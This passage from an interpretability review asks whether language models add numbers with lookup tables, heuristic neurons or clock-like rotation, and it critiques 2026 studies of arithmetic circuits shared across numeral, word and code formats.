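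The disagreement is partly about names. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that responds to every tenth sum as a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as part of a clock. The periodic addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B fit either description, but they are a poor match for a lookup table with one unit per pair of digits. These neurons can multiply two inputs, as the trigonometric identity requires, but that doesn't show that they do.

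The dictionary may also make Haiku's method look more like a lookup table than it is. A CLT would need something like lookup features even to reproduce a model that multiplies, because of the parallelogram constraint.

Experiments should be able to distinguish a lookup table from a clock, which adds by rotation. If the 6-and-9 feature is a table entry, inhibiting it across all 10,000 two-digit sums should cause errors mainly in the 200 where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Removing part of a clock should cause errors for many pairs of digits. A more decisive experiment would be to train a small model on text that never requires adding 6 and 9. The model should still get such sums right if it has learned a rotation, but a table would have no entry for them.

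Neither experiment would measure reuse across contexts. A model could have a perfect clock algorithm that it used only for written sums, or a lookup table that it used everywhere. Lindsey and colleagues call Haiku's addition features a generalisable abstraction, and the evidence supports this in the sense that the model uses the features in many contexts. To reach the same feature, the model must turn a digit on the page and a fact about a journal into the same kind of signal. This conversion is a real abstraction, but it happens before the addition and is compatible with any method of adding.

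### Heuristics that several formats share

A bag of heuristics can be general across contexts. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the same arithmetic neurons in symbolic problems, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and operation in three base Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

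The three formats overlapped most when only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer were kept, and less as lower-ranked neurons were added. This suggests that the formats share a core of high-ranked neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format. The paper also reports that the shared neurons consistently belong to the same heuristic families in all three formats. If so, the formats share a set of rules for particular cases, and the sharing can be explained without a single procedure for all numbers.

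Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97 percent of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using different circuits.

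The transfer doesn't quite establish that conclusion, though it may be right. They copied activity at the final position from layer 16 onwards, where their own probes show that the answer is already available, so they may simply have copied the finished answer from the successful run. Transferring only the two numbers, at an earlier layer, would be more informative because it would test whether the failing run could then add them.

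### Sharing and accuracy

If sharing is important to how a model calculates, it should also accompany correct answers. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, using 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For example, "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

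To find the neurons responsible, they paired each problem with a version that has the opposite signs, such as 44 − 22. They scored each MLP neuron at the last position by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two versions by a gradient, much as Li and Subramani did. The score estimates how much the neuron contributed to the model's preference for its answer to one problem over its answer to the other.

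They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because the model gets most answers wrong in some formats. The circuit for a format is the 1 percent of neurons with the highest average scores.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
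| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random circuits of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. An overlap of 0.145 means that the circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, which is far more than chance but well short of complete sharing. Models also do better on the formats with more overlap, but three formats are too few to conclude much from this pattern.

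The results for single problems are more convincing. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the neurons in the numeral circuit. In English, this total was significantly higher for correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. When the numeral circuit contributed little, the model almost always failed. When it contributed a lot, the model succeeded more often but still made many mistakes. Sharing therefore predicts failure better than success, which makes sense if shared addition neurons are necessary but the model can still misread a number or make an error when producing the output.

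An intervention on the same neurons gave a similar result. The researchers ran the flipped problem but replaced the numeral circuit's activity with its values from the original problem. This restored more of the original preference on problems the model could solve. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than for random neurons.

The direction of causation is less clear. A model that doesn't map "ventidue" to 22 has nothing to pass to its addition neurons, so their low contribution could result from a failure to interpret the problem. The intervention shows that the neurons influence the answer when the model succeeds, but not that activating them would correct the answer when it fails. The transfers by Naganna and colleagues come closer to testing this, though the difficulty about finished answers still applies.

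In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness better than the numeral circuit did. It accounted for 11.9 percent of the variation in correctness in English, against 11.0 percent for the circuit, and 20.4 percent in Spanish, against 5.3 percent. A shared lookup table would produce the same correlations as a shared clock algorithm, and De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that finding shared neurons doesn't show which algorithm they carry out.

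### What follows from a shared head or a shared feature

An attention head takes its content from the prompt. The mover heads that Merullo and colleagues studied copy a name in one task and a colour in another. If a head finds and copies the right item whatever that item is, the model handles many inputs with one general step, which a lookup table lacks. But it is hard to show that the head follows the same rule each time.

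A lookup feature gives a fixed output for a single combination of inputs. When it recurs in a citation, it is clearer what the two contexts share, but they share only one entry. The antonym features in Haiku are broader. They worked on both "small" and "hot", so they come closer to representing an operation. Whether a shared feature points to a general step therefore depends on how many inputs it handles, which researchers have to measure separately from the number of contexts it appears in.

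When two tasks depend on the same attention heads, a shared answer format is an important alternative explanation. The eight heads that Li and colleagues chose on artificial prompts also mattered when the model had to judge which claim had more reports behind it. But both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads could help turn any judgement into "yes" or "no" without comparing quantities. Comparison with random heads from the same layers doesn't control for this. A yes-or-no question with nothing to count would be a better control, because ablating the heads should do little harm there if their function is to weigh evidence.

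Another possible explanation for number features is that they handle numbers in general. A feature for "ends in 6" might be active on sums, dates and prices without taking part in addition. The sign-flipped problems exclude some of these cases, such as neurons that only respond to 44, because a neuron that is equally active on 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 scores zero. A neuron that promotes answers in the sixties would still score highly, no matter how the model arrived at 66.

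In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared the circuits used for three tasks. The model had to calculate the answer to an expression in numerals, such as "2 * 1 + 3", write the same expression in words, or calculate the answer when the expression was already in words. The calculation circuits were similar for numerals and words, but calculating and spelling out used different circuits, even when the expression in numerals was the same. That difference would be unexpected if circuits depended mainly on the numbers in the prompt.

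Kisako and colleagues found this pattern in five models, and also found that arithmetic circuits differ from grammar circuits. They compared the connections between components and tested whether one task's circuit could support another task. Two tasks can use the same MLP blocks with different connections between them, which may explain why they found clear differences where Li and Subramani's component circuits looked so alike.

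The result counts against general number processing as a full explanation of shared arithmetic circuits. But the comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because the main experiments score only the first token of each answer. The model only has to write "two" to begin spelling out "2 * 1 + 3". Naming the larger of two numbers would be a harder control, because the model would have to use both numbers without adding them.

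The operand plots and the citation swap make it unlikely that Haiku's addition feature does general number processing, but they don't show how much of the table the contexts share. The swap from 1995 to 1998 involved only two of the table's 55 entries, 6 + 9 and 9 + 9. The model might use the same entries across contexts for some pairs and separate ones for others, depending on how often each pair occurs in its training text. Repeating the swap with other digits, in both citations and timetables, would settle this even if we don't know how the model fills in the table.
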